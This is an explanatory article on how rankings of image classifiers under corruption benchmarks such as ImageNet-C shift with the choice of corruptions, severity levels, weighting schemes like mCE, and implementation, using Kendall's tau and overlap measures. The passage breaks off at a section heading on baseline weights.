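# How robustness rankings depend on the choice of corruptions, severity levels and implementation

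## How a corruption test turns model errors into a ranking

A corruption robustness test measures how accurately an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to a category, labels damaged pictures. Testers take images whose correct labels they know, add a defect such as noise, blur, fog or compression, count how often each model picks the wrong label, and rank the models from fewest errors to most. A corruption is a defined change to an image that leaves its correct label unchanged, such as heavy static added to a photo of a frog. Corruption tests measure average performance on damage that doesn't depend on the model being tested. They don't cover adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker tailors to one model to find its worst case.

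Researchers use the resulting rankings to decide which training methods and architectures to build on. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a public leaderboard for common corruptions. Buyers choosing a classifier for a camera or a vehicle can use the same rankings to decide which model to deploy. Assessors who test a product against a standard have a stricter requirement, because a colleague elsewhere who tests the same models should get the same order. But two unchanged models can swap places when a choice in the test changes, which is called a ranking reversal.

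### The design of ImageNet-C

The reference point for this kind of testing is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built it by applying 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
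- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, from 1 (lightest) to 5, which gives 75 combinations and 3.75 million test images. Some corruptions also vary randomly within a level. For example, the code generates a new fog cloud for every image. The published images are lightly compressed JPEG files.

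Models are not supposed to be trained on the corruptions used to test them, because their scores would then overstate how well they handle corruptions they haven't seen. In an early draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 combinations. In the 2019 version, they discourage the practice and ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the test corruptions. They allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and on ordinary crops and mirror images. For tuning, they supply four extra corruptions, one per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), which is why some later papers count 19 corruptions rather than 15.

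CIFAR-10-C, a small-image counterpart, allows quicker experiments. *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) provides the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each 32 pixels square, at each of the five severity levels. A ranking on these images is weak evidence about larger photographs, because Hendrycks and Dietterich reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness at larger sizes. The design has since spread beyond classifiers. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on images corrupted at low, middle and high severity.

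Many of the models in these comparisons share an architecture and differ only in data augmentation, which means training a model on altered copies of its training images, such as cropped, recoloured or noisy ones. The label stays the same, so the model learns to ignore the alteration. On the leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich keep with their code, all the entries build on one network, ResNet-50, and many are augmentation methods. The leaderboard uses mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a model's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the results. Ordinary training gives 76.7%, and the best entry, which combines the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, gives 53.6%. The same page warns that some methods help on some corruptions and hurt on others. A more recent paper, *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*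 (2026), compares several ways of adding noise during training, on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a newer architecture, and breaks the errors down by severity level and by corruption.

### The error table and the general score

A corruption test first produces an error table for each model, with a row for each corruption and a column for each severity level. Each cell gives the percentage of images the model got wrong under that corruption at that level. For ImageNet-C, the table has 75 cells. The model's error rate on the undamaged images, called its clean error, is recorded separately.

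Tables of 75 numbers do not sort themselves into an order, so the testers reduce each one to a single score. Nearly all the scores in use are weighted sums:

score(f) = Σ w(c, s) × E(f, c, s)

Here E(f, c, s) is the error of model f under corruption c at severity level s, w(c, s) is the weight of that cell, and the sum runs over all cells. The weights are zero or positive, and the model with the lowest score ranks first. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) uses the same form for benchmarks of every kind. Each model has a profile of losses, but the profiles give no ranking until a user supplies a vector of weights, and each vector induces its own ordering of the models.

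Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Under that definition, the right weights for a dashboard camera in Norway differ from those for a warehouse robot. The published score divides a model's errors on each of the 15 corruptions by AlexNet's and weights the results equally, rather than by measured frequency.

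Recent papers that use ImageNet-C or its smaller relatives do not agree on the weights either:

- *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) takes the plain average accuracy over 19 corruptions and five levels.
- *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), on methods that adjust a model while it is in use, tests 15 corruptions at level 5 only.
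- *SwordBench* (2026), on methods for steering a model's internal representation of an image, leaves level 5 out, on the ground that the damage often hides the object.

The last two serve different purposes and have no cell in common. Although both use the name "ImageNet-C", the same models may not rank highest on both.

Choosing the corruptions, how much each counts and the severity levels amounts to choosing w, and leaves the errors unchanged. In a table with a cell for every corruption at every strength that anyone might test, dropping fog gives the fog cells a weight of zero, and adding a sixth severity level moves some weight to cells that had none.

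Changing the code or the seed (the number that determines a random generator's draws) alters E instead. A different implementation of fog, way of shrinking the image or random draw produces different test images, so the models make different errors even though w is the same. Sampling the test images also affects E. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses random subsets of 100,000 images at each severity level, roughly a tenth of what 19 corruptions would yield, and different subsets would shift the errors a little.

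Anyone with the full error tables can use a spreadsheet to calculate how new weights affect the ranking, but finding out how new code affects it requires running the models again.

### When new weights can reverse an order

The figures below are constructed for illustration and describe no real models. They are error rates in per cent.

| Cell | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 1 | 30 | 32 | −2 |
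| Noise, level 5 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Fog, level 1 | 30 | 26 | +4 |
| Fog, level 5 | 50 | 44 | +6 |
| Average, equal weights | 45.0 | 45.5 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, A wins by half a point. If the testers leave out noise, B wins with an average error of 35 to A's 40. If they keep both corruptions but count fog twice, B wins 42.0 to 43.3. B also wins on level 1 alone, 29 to 30, but A wins on level 5 alone, 60 to 62. These comparisons all use the same four rows of errors. Changing the errors can also reverse the ranking. If another noise routine raises A's error in the second row from 70 to 73 and changes nothing else, A's average becomes 45.75 and B wins with equal weights.

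The signs in the table's last column determine whether changing the weights can change the winner. If we call the entries in that column D, the gap between the two scores is the sum of w × D over the cells. When D has mixed signs, as here, a tester can make either model win by putting all the weight on a cell that favours it. When D is negative in every cell, no set of non-negative weights can make the sum positive. One model then dominates the other, meaning it has the lower error in every cell.

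Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove for weighted sums in general that two alternatives keep their order under every weighting if and only if one is at least as good as the other on each component. They focus on measures like the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and standard of living into one figure per country.

The size of a lead is a poor guide to whether it would survive a change in weights. A third constructed model, C, has an error half a point below B's in all four cells. C averages 45.0, the same as A, so both lead B by half a point. A modest change in weights puts B ahead of A, but no weighting can put B ahead of C. Dominance protects a lead only against new weights, so C would still fall behind B if new code raised C's errors by one point and left B's unchanged.

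A reversal that requires putting all the weight on one cell may not trouble testers, since few would choose such weights. Foster and colleagues therefore also measure how far the weights must move to reverse the order. They mix the original weights with a share of arbitrary other weights and look for the largest share at which the order cannot flip. For two models, this share is the lead divided by the sum of the lead and the largest single-cell gap in the other direction. For A and B it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 6), or about 8%, so moving that much of the weight onto heavy fog would erase A's lead.

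Real models show both patterns. In the 2019 results of Hendrycks and Dietterich, ResNet-18 has an mCE of 84.7 and VGG-19, an older design, has 88.9. But VGG-19 does better on fog (75 against 78, as percentages of AlexNet's error) and brightness (68 against 69), so a test of those two corruptions alone would rank it ahead of ResNet-18. ResNet-18's overall lead is much harder to reverse than A's over B. If all corruptions started with equal weight, nearly three fifths of the total weight would have to move to fog before VGG-19 drew level.

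ResNet-50, by contrast, has a lower figure than VGG-19 with batch normalisation on all 15 corruptions. Re-weighting the corruptions therefore cannot reverse their order, as long as the five severity levels count equally within each corruption. The published figures don't show whether ResNet-50 is also better at each level, because they add the five levels together, and a model can have a lower total despite doing worse at level 1.

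Weights must be non-negative because a negative weight can make a model rank lower even when it makes fewer errors on every corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from each model's corrupted error, and from AlexNet's, to measure how much a model declines. Clean error therefore has a negative weight. ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions but has a worse relative mCE, 105.0 against 103.9, because its clean error is much lower (23.9% against 30.2%). A buyer who wants the fewest mistakes in fog has no reason to prefer ResNet-18 because of its better relative mCE.

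### Kendall's tau

A list of 20 models contains 190 pairs, too many to discuss one at a time. Kendall's tau condenses the agreement between two rankings into one number. For every pair of models, check whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Then, if there are no ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For example, the order of four of the 2019 models by clean error, from best to worst, is ResNet-50, VGG-19, ResNet-18, AlexNet. By mCE, it is ResNet-50, ResNet-18, VGG-19, AlexNet. Four models make six pairs. Only VGG-19 and ResNet-18 switch order and the other five pairs keep theirs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

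With four models, a single flip lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, but with 20 models it lowers tau only to 0.99. Values of tau from lists of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. Tau also counts a flip at the bottom of the list the same as a flip at the top, although a buyer who will take only the best model cares only about the top. A report of tau should therefore include the number of models and whether the leader changed.

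Tests of language models give some idea of how much re-scoring the same results can change a ranking. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) re-scores eight submissions to one coding benchmark after capping the penalty from any single bad task. The order flips in 8 of the 28 pairs, giving a tau of 0.43. That benchmark scores by harmonic mean rather than weighted sum, but the mechanism is the same. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examine a leaderboard that ranks 4,576 models by their average on six benchmarks, and find that random weightings change the leader 38% of the time. The model that leads under equal weights is 441st on the mathematics benchmark. Neither the tau nor the 38% carries over to image corruptions, where the cells may agree with one another more or less than these tasks do.

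The number of model pairs that re-weighting cannot reverse depends on how far the cells agree. In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth link the share of these weight-proof pairs to Kendall's tau between the components of an index. With two cells and no ties, a pair is weight-proof exactly when both cells put it in the same order, so the share of such pairs is (1 + tau) / 2, where tau compares the two cells' rankings. If the rankings under heavy noise and heavy fog have a tau of 0.5, three quarters of the pairs are weight-proof. Adding more cells can lower that share but never raise it, because a dominant model has to win in all of them.

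## Which corruptions are on the list

Two tests can use the same images, severity levels and scoring rule and still rank the same models differently because they apply different corruptions. The choice of corruptions matters more when the models' ranking varies more from one corruption to another. If fog and snow produce the same ranking, a tester needs to measure only one of them, but if the rankings differ, the choice between them can change which model ranks first.

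Papers can use the same benchmark name for different lists of corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* and *SwordBench* both count the four tuning corruptions as part of ImageNet-C, for a total of 19. For its later experiments, *SwordBench* keeps only shot noise and Gaussian noise, because only those two lowered accuracy consistently across the networks it tried. *BIRD* (2025), which is about passing robustness from one network to another, trains the first network on the main 15 and tests the second on the other four. Its list of the 15 names brightness twice and omits elastic stretching, so a reader can't be sure which corruptions the first network was trained on.

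### The overlapping score

ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but only one corruption that brightens the image. Its score may therefore count a model's ability to handle noise three times. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measure overlap between corruptions by testing whether training a model on one also helps it with another.

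They start from a robustness score, R, which is a model's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. A model that labels 80% of clean images and 60% of noisy images correctly has an R of 0.75 for noise. For two corruptions, c1 and c2, the procedure has six steps:

1. Make two corrupted versions of the training images, one with c1 and one with c2.
2. Train three models with the same architecture and settings: m1 with c1 added to its training, m2 with c2 added, and a standard model, s, on clean images only.
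3. Corrupt the test images in the same two ways.
4. Measure the accuracy of all three models on the clean test images and on both corrupted versions.
5. Compute R for each model under each corruption.
6. Combine the results into the overlapping score:

O(c1, c2) = max{0, ½ × [(R(m1, c2) − R(s, c2)) / (R(m2, c2) − R(s, c2)) + (R(m2, c1) − R(s, c1)) / (R(m1, c1) − R(s, c1))]}

The numerator of the first fraction is the gain in performance under c2 from training on c1, and the denominator is the gain from training on c2 itself. The second fraction is the same with c1 and c2 swapped. If the two corruptions are identical, both fractions equal 1, and so does the score. The score is 0 if training on neither corruption improves performance under the other.

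Suppose the standard model has an R of 0.40 under noise and 0.50 under blur. Training on noise raises these to 0.90 and 0.62, and training on blur raises them to 0.60 and 0.90. Under blur, noise training gains 0.12, which is 30% of the 0.40 that blur training gains. Under noise, blur training gains 0.20, which is 40% of the 0.50 that noise training gains. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.35.

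Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a tenth of ImageNet's categories. This took thirty trained models and two weeks on one graphics processor. They got very similar results with two architectures, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Both are convolutional networks, so we can't tell from this whether the pattern also holds for vision transformers.

The three noises overlap heavily. The noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlap significantly as a group, and all of them damage fine texture. They make up nine of the 15 corruptions on the list. A model that has learned to cope with lost texture can therefore improve its score on nine corruptions, compared with mainly one for a model that has learned to cope with a change in brightness.

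### Two corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't cover

Laugros and colleagues then tested whether this imbalance shows up in real models. They split ImageNet-C into the eight corruptions that contribute most to the overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the remaining seven. They also looked for corruptions that ImageNet-C misses altogether, trying candidates such as shearing, rain and coarser pixel values. Two had an overlapping score of zero with all 15:

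- Border paints the edges of the image in a single random shade, in a band 10 to 45 pixels wide.
- Obstruction covers a randomly placed square, with sides of 50 to 120 pixels, in a single random shade.

On an image 224 pixels square, the widest border hides about 64% of the picture and the largest square about 29%.

The table gives their results for five ResNet-50 models, as percentages of AlexNet's error, so lower is better. One model had ordinary training, and the other four used augmentation. SIN+IN adds images redrawn in another style, AugMix blends several simple alterations of a picture, ANT adds noise optimized to be harmful, and DeepAugment distorts a network's internal representation of the picture.

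| Model | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

DeepAugment has the lowest error on both halves of ImageNet-C and the highest on both added corruptions, border and obstruction. SIN+IN and ANT also do worse than ordinary training on both added corruptions, while AugMix does slightly better on border and ties on obstruction. Eight of the ten pairs of models change order between the first column and the border column, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.6.

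Results also differ between the two halves of ImageNet-C. All four augmentation methods gain more on the overlapping half (10 to 22 points) than on the other half (5 to 10 points). ANT beats AugMix by six points on the overlapping half but trails it by three on the other. ANT wins overall because the overlapping half contains eight of the 15 corruptions. AugMix would rank higher if that half carried less than a third of the weight.

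These reversals are large, but they may not change the overall ranking when the list is long. If we add border and obstruction to the 15 and weight all 17 equally, DeepAugment still leads AugMix, by about 61.5 to 64.5. A tester would need to add roughly eight corruptions of this kind before AugMix moved ahead. Border and obstruction are also extreme cases, because the researchers picked them for not overlapping with the existing list. A corruption picked at random would probably reorder the models less.

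### When training resembles the test

Researchers usually keep the test corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this precaution is too weak, because a training alteration with a different name can look much the same as a test corruption. In one small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained models on pictures overlaid with shifted, sheared or rotated copies of themselves. An overlay of shifted copies looks like a blur, and these models did much better under motion blur even though their training included none. Training on colour changes brought no such benefit.

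To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues represent each alteration by its effect on a trained network. They run a picture through the network before and after the alteration, take the difference in the last hidden layer, and average it over a sample of pictures. This gives a vector f for each alteration, and similar alterations have vectors that lie close together. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

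MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − mean of f(c)‖

Here A is a large random sample of the alterations that the method produces, and the mean is over random instances of the corruption. The measure is the distance from the average version of the corruption to the nearest alteration that the model might see in training.

The minimal sample distance uses the training alteration nearest to the corruption, because a few relevant examples are enough to keep the error low. Models trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training images contained it. The minimal sample distance also stayed low over this range. The distance between the average training alteration and impulse noise predicted the error badly because it grew steadily.

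For a larger test, they took nine simple alterations, such as rotation and translation, and trained a model on each of the 512 possible combinations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so models tended to make fewer mistakes on a corruption when their training was closer to it. Some resemblances are hard to guess from the names. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, is close to frosted-glass blur, probably because that blur shuffles neighbouring pixels and so acts like noise. For brightness, distance barely predicts error.

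If augmentation helps because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the picture, and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C. They set the severity levels so that a model with ordinary training makes about as many errors on the new corruptions as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they did not choose corruptions to make any particular method do badly.

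The next table shows average error in per cent, not divided by AlexNet's error. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of each method's improvement over ordinary training that remains on the new list.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | New list | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
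| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian loses the most. On ImageNet-C it is level with AugMix and almost nine points better than ordinary training, but on the new list it is only one point better. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of simple alterations, trails Patch Gaussian by almost six points on ImageNet-C but beats it on the new list. ANT falls behind AugMix. The two DeepAugment models remain the top two and keep a little over half of their improvement. Four of the 28 pairs change order, which gives a tau of 0.71, but the reversal between AutoAugment and Stylized-ImageNet rests on a difference of 0.1 points. Other researchers trained the three models that use ANT or DeepAugment, with different settings, so comparing them with the rest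 is less exact.

The reversals are bigger when the ranking includes models that don't rely on augmentation. Mintun and colleagues tested five of these, and none had a much higher error rate on the new list than on the old one. The small vision transformer among them has an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new list. DeepAugment with AugMix has an error rate 3.5 points lower than the transformer's on ImageNet-C but 7.2 points higher on the new list, even though the two lists are equally difficult on average.

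Even with ten corruptions, the results depend on which ones are included. Without blue-noise sampling (scattered dark pixels) and the checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Blue-noise sampling also fits poorly in a list of unfamiliar corruptions because it resembles impulse noise, and every augmentation method reduces error on it. Mintun and colleagues concede that its large measured distance from ImageNet-C may be a fault in their measure.

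The checkerboard results support the border and obstruction findings. A checkerboard hides parts of the picture, and here too DeepAugment, ANT and Stylized-ImageNet do worse than ordinary training, by three to eight points, while AugMix does better. Two research groups identified the same weakness using different code and different ways of finding new corruptions. ImageNet-C contains no corruption that simply covers part of the object, so a ranking on it does not reveal this weakness.

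*BIRD* uses the four tuning corruptions as a test of unfamiliar damage, and the same reasoning casts doubt on that use. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble noises and blurs on the main list. Mintun and colleagues note that the four are perceptually similar to ImageNet-C and would not expect them to work well for validation. They recommend splitting the corruptions into dissimilar groups, one for developing a method and one for testing it.

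### How closely single corruptions agree

The studies above compare a handful of models trained in deliberately different ways. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) instead tested all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of network designs. All of them had the same training, which altered the images only by flipping and cropping. Differences between them therefore come from the network's design, and no model had an advantage from augmentation that resembled the test.

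Jung and colleagues ranked the architectures by accuracy under each CIFAR-10-C corruption at severity level 3 and computed Kendall's tau for each pair of rankings. They show the coefficients in a heatmap and describe the rankings as "mostly uncorrelated". If tau between two corruptions were zero, half of all pairs of models would reverse their order from one corruption to the other. For 6,466 architectures, that is about 10 million of 21 million pairs.

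Many of those reversals would be trivial. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so thousands of architectures must differ from the next in the ranking by only a few correctly classified images, and almost any change to the test would reorder them. The result is a strong reason not to choose among similar designs on the basis of one corruption. It is weaker evidence about how a few clearly different models would rank on full-sized photographs, partly because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels square.

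Recent figures for ImageNet-C suggest much closer agreement there. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that predicts how well a model will handle unfamiliar data before anyone collects that data. Across 27 models, the order by this score matches the order by accuracy on each of the 15 corruptions, with a Spearman correlation between 0.756 for contrast and 0.929 for brightness. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings on the same scale as Kendall's tau, from 1 to −1.) Two rankings that both resemble a third must also resemble each other to some extent. If their correlations with the third are a and b, their correlation with each other is at least

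ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The rankings under contrast and brightness must correlate with each other at 0.46 or more. The rankings under Gaussian, shot and impulse noise each correlate with the score at about 0.89, so they must correlate with one another at 0.59 or more. These are minimums, and the true correlations may be much higher.

The two studies differ in image size, models, training and severity levels, so they don't contradict each other. But a tester can't assume in advance that either study's findings will apply.

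Agreement between the rankings also depends on how the tester measures robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores, then tested 21 models on all of them. The average correlation was 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different ones. The paper measured each model's drop from its clean accuracy, whereas *STAMP* uses accuracy itself. A model that is better at recognising objects tends to be more accurate under every corruption, which makes the rankings more alike. Subtracting clean accuracy removes much of that shared advantage, so the scores depend more on the particular corruption.

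### Matching the list to its use

Laugros and colleagues call ImageNet-C unbalanced because it rewards robustness to blur more than robustness to changes in brightness, and they see no reason to value robustness to blur more. Some users do have a reason, because they encounter some corruptions far more often than others. For a camera on a delivery robot that shakes as it moves and works under constant indoor lighting, a list with four blurs and one change in brightness may give a more useful ranking than a perfectly balanced list.

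This buyer can still use the overlapping score to see which abilities the list counts several times. How much each ability should count depends on where the camera will work, which the score doesn't measure. A tester who wants unequal coverage can include several related corruptions or give one of them an explicit weight. An explicit weight is easier for others to see and change.

A recent study of vision-language models shows how testers select corruptions in practice. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, examined whether GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all since superseded, can judge how likely their answers are to be right when the image is damaged. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand, which kept their sets of images small. They tested three of the 15 corruptions and give a reason for each choice:

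- They took Gaussian noise to stand for all the noises, because the noises have very similar effects and digital cameras are prone to this one.
- They took defocus blur and left out motion and zoom blur, which might change what a picture means.
- They took JPEG compression as the most realistic of the 15, since people share so many compressed images.

The first reason agrees with the overlapping scores. The second applies the requirement that a corruption must leave the correct answer unchanged, which can fail when the question is about movement. The three choices cover less than they seem to, because noise, blur and JPEG compression all damage fine texture, and none of them tests weather, brightness or contrast. GPT-4V had the best-calibrated confidence of the three models under all three corruptions in the easier of the two question-answering tasks, so it would stay first there however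 the corruptions were weighted. But that result is little evidence of how it would compare in fog. We also don't know whether these models share the overlaps that Laugros and colleagues found in much older networks.

Matching the list of corruptions to its use also assumes that models rank in the same order under an artificial corruption as under the real condition. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested this for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene. The study compared how models trained on clear-weather driving images performed under the 15 corruptions at severity level 3 and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

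| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The paper concludes from the first row that testers can use artificial corruptions in place of real photographs, but the other rows show that this depends on the corruption. Artificial snow is a good guide to real snow. Artificial fog is a poor guide to real fog, and artificial frost is a better guide to it. A buyer in a foggy region would therefore get a more useful ranking from the frost corruption than from the fog corruption. The low figure for brightness is less surprising, because that corruption lightens pictures, whereas night darkens them.

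These correlations are between scores, not rankings, and come from one task and one severity level. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports a strong correlation for the average and for snow, and weak ones for fog and brightness, but it adds little independent support because it compares the same corruptions at the same level with the same real photographs. Even so, the results show that sharing a name with a real condition is no evidence that an artificial corruption will produce the same ranking. It is worth checking artificial corruptions against real images from the intended setting, even if the tester has only a small set.

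Some real faults have no counterpart on the standard lists. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, sort image damage by how it looks and by where it arises, which can be the environment, the lens or sensor, the software that processes or compresses the picture, or the hardware that transmits it. Blur, for example, can come from bad focus, movement during the exposure or smoothing by the camera's software, and a model that copes with one kind may fail on another. They ran an object detector on 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality and 16 based on camera and system failures, including abrupt breakdowns that the usual corruptions represent poorly.

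Their main results concern a single detector, so they don't show that a list of camera faults would rank detectors differently. The scheme is more useful as a checklist. A tester can go through the four sources for a given camera and see which ones the list leaves out.

### When the use is unknown

A developer who releases a general-purpose model can't list the conditions it will meet. In that case, the argument for a broad and balanced list is stronger, and Laugros and colleagues provide some evidence for it. Using their six categories, they generated thousands of lists at random and checked how well each one predicted the drop in accuracy of the same 21 models on five collections of unusual real images, including sketches, artworks and objects seen from odd angles. They found three things that help:

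- **Covering more categories.** Lists of six corruptions from two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the real collections. Lists of six corruptions from six categories reached 0.716.
- **Covering the categories evenly.** Among lists of 12 that covered all six categories, the average fell from 0.740 for even coverage to 0.680 for the most uneven.
- **Using more corruptions.** With even coverage of all six categories, going from six corruptions to 18 raised the average from 0.716 to 0.748.

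ImageNet-C, with its 15 corruptions, reached 0.702, slightly less than the average for lists of six well-spread corruptions. The differences are modest and don't hold for every collection. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of ordinary photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet, ImageNet-C predicted better than the balanced lists of 18 corruptions, by 0.857 to 0.785. The authors could not explain this exception. Sketches and artworks are also very different from photographs affected by dirty lenses or bad weather, so a list that predicts performance well on one may not do so on the other.

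In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar damage. Developers now train many vision models on huge collections of web images, which include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a high score may mean that the model has seen this kind of damage before. Asking researchers to keep the test corruptions out of training does not help when nobody controls what the training images contain.

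Their alternative is a list of six deliberately artificial distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another pastes stickers over it, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models on these distortions and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad categories. Models whose scores had levelled off near the same value on ImageNet-C scored very differently on the new list. Among nine models trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar images. To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, they trained one model on the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

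A wider spread of scores makes a ranking less vulnerable to small disturbances, because fewer models are nearly tied. Part of the spread is deliberate, since Li and colleagues strengthened each distortion until either people or one particular vision transformer did no better than chance. A model that is best at recognising a dog behind stickers may not be the best at recognising one in fog. Their list therefore suits a buyer who is worried about damage no one has anticipated, but is a poor choice for one who knows the camera will face rain.

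In either case, testers need to choose the list without looking at how the competing models perform. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), a paper on comparing models' mistakes with people's, considers dropping the test conditions in which the two differ too much in accuracy for the comparison to be informative. It points out that the conditions would then depend on the model, making the comparison unfair. *SwordBench* comes close to this problem by keeping the two noises that lowered accuracy most consistently. That is a sensible way to find a difficult test for comparing steering methods, but a ranking of the networks themselves on those two noises would depend on which networks were used to choose them.

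None of these 2025 and 2026 studies repeats the comparison by Mintun and colleagues with current models, so the size of the ranking reversals between lists today is unknown. Some researchers now report results on several lists. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) gives separate classification results for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the ten from Mintun and colleagues, and 12 others that use the three-dimensional layout of the scene, so readers can see whether a method leads on all three lists. The paper also averages these results with those of a fourth test, which applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to a newer set of photographs, so those 15 corruptions still account for half of the average.

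## How the corruptions are weighted and combined

Testers who agree on a list of corruptions still have to combine each model's results into one score to rank the models. Three common scores are mean error, mean corruption error (mCE) and relative mCE. In the formulas below, E(f, c) is the error rate of model f under corruption c, averaged over the severity levels, and E(f, clean) is the model's clean error. B is the baseline model, which is AlexNet in ImageNet-C, and n is the number of corruptions.

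mean error(f) = (1/n) × Σ E(f, c)

mCE(f) = (1/n) × Σ [E(f, c) / E(B, c)]

relative mCE(f) = (1/n) × Σ [(E(f, c) − E(f, clean)) / (E(B, c) − E(B, clean))]

Testers usually give mCE and relative mCE as percentages, so the baseline scores 100.

Mean error is how often a model would be wrong if all the corruptions were equally common. mCE is relative to a baseline model, so an mCE of 80 means that the model's error averages 80% of the baseline's, not that the model gets 80% of images wrong. Relative mCE is the same ratio for the increase in error from clean to corrupted images.

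A model with a higher mCE than the baseline can still be more robust to some corruptions. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4 but makes fewer errors than the baseline, AlexNet, under fog, brightness and contrast. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) treats a model with a higher mCE as less robust than the baseline, which is true only on average.

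Papers also use the name mCE for different things. *VITA* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on data augmentation, reports an mCE on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C it is the plain mean of 75 error rates, so the paper's best result, 8.9, is the average percentage of images misclassified. On ImageNet-C it is the error relative to AlexNet's.

### The baseline's errors as weights

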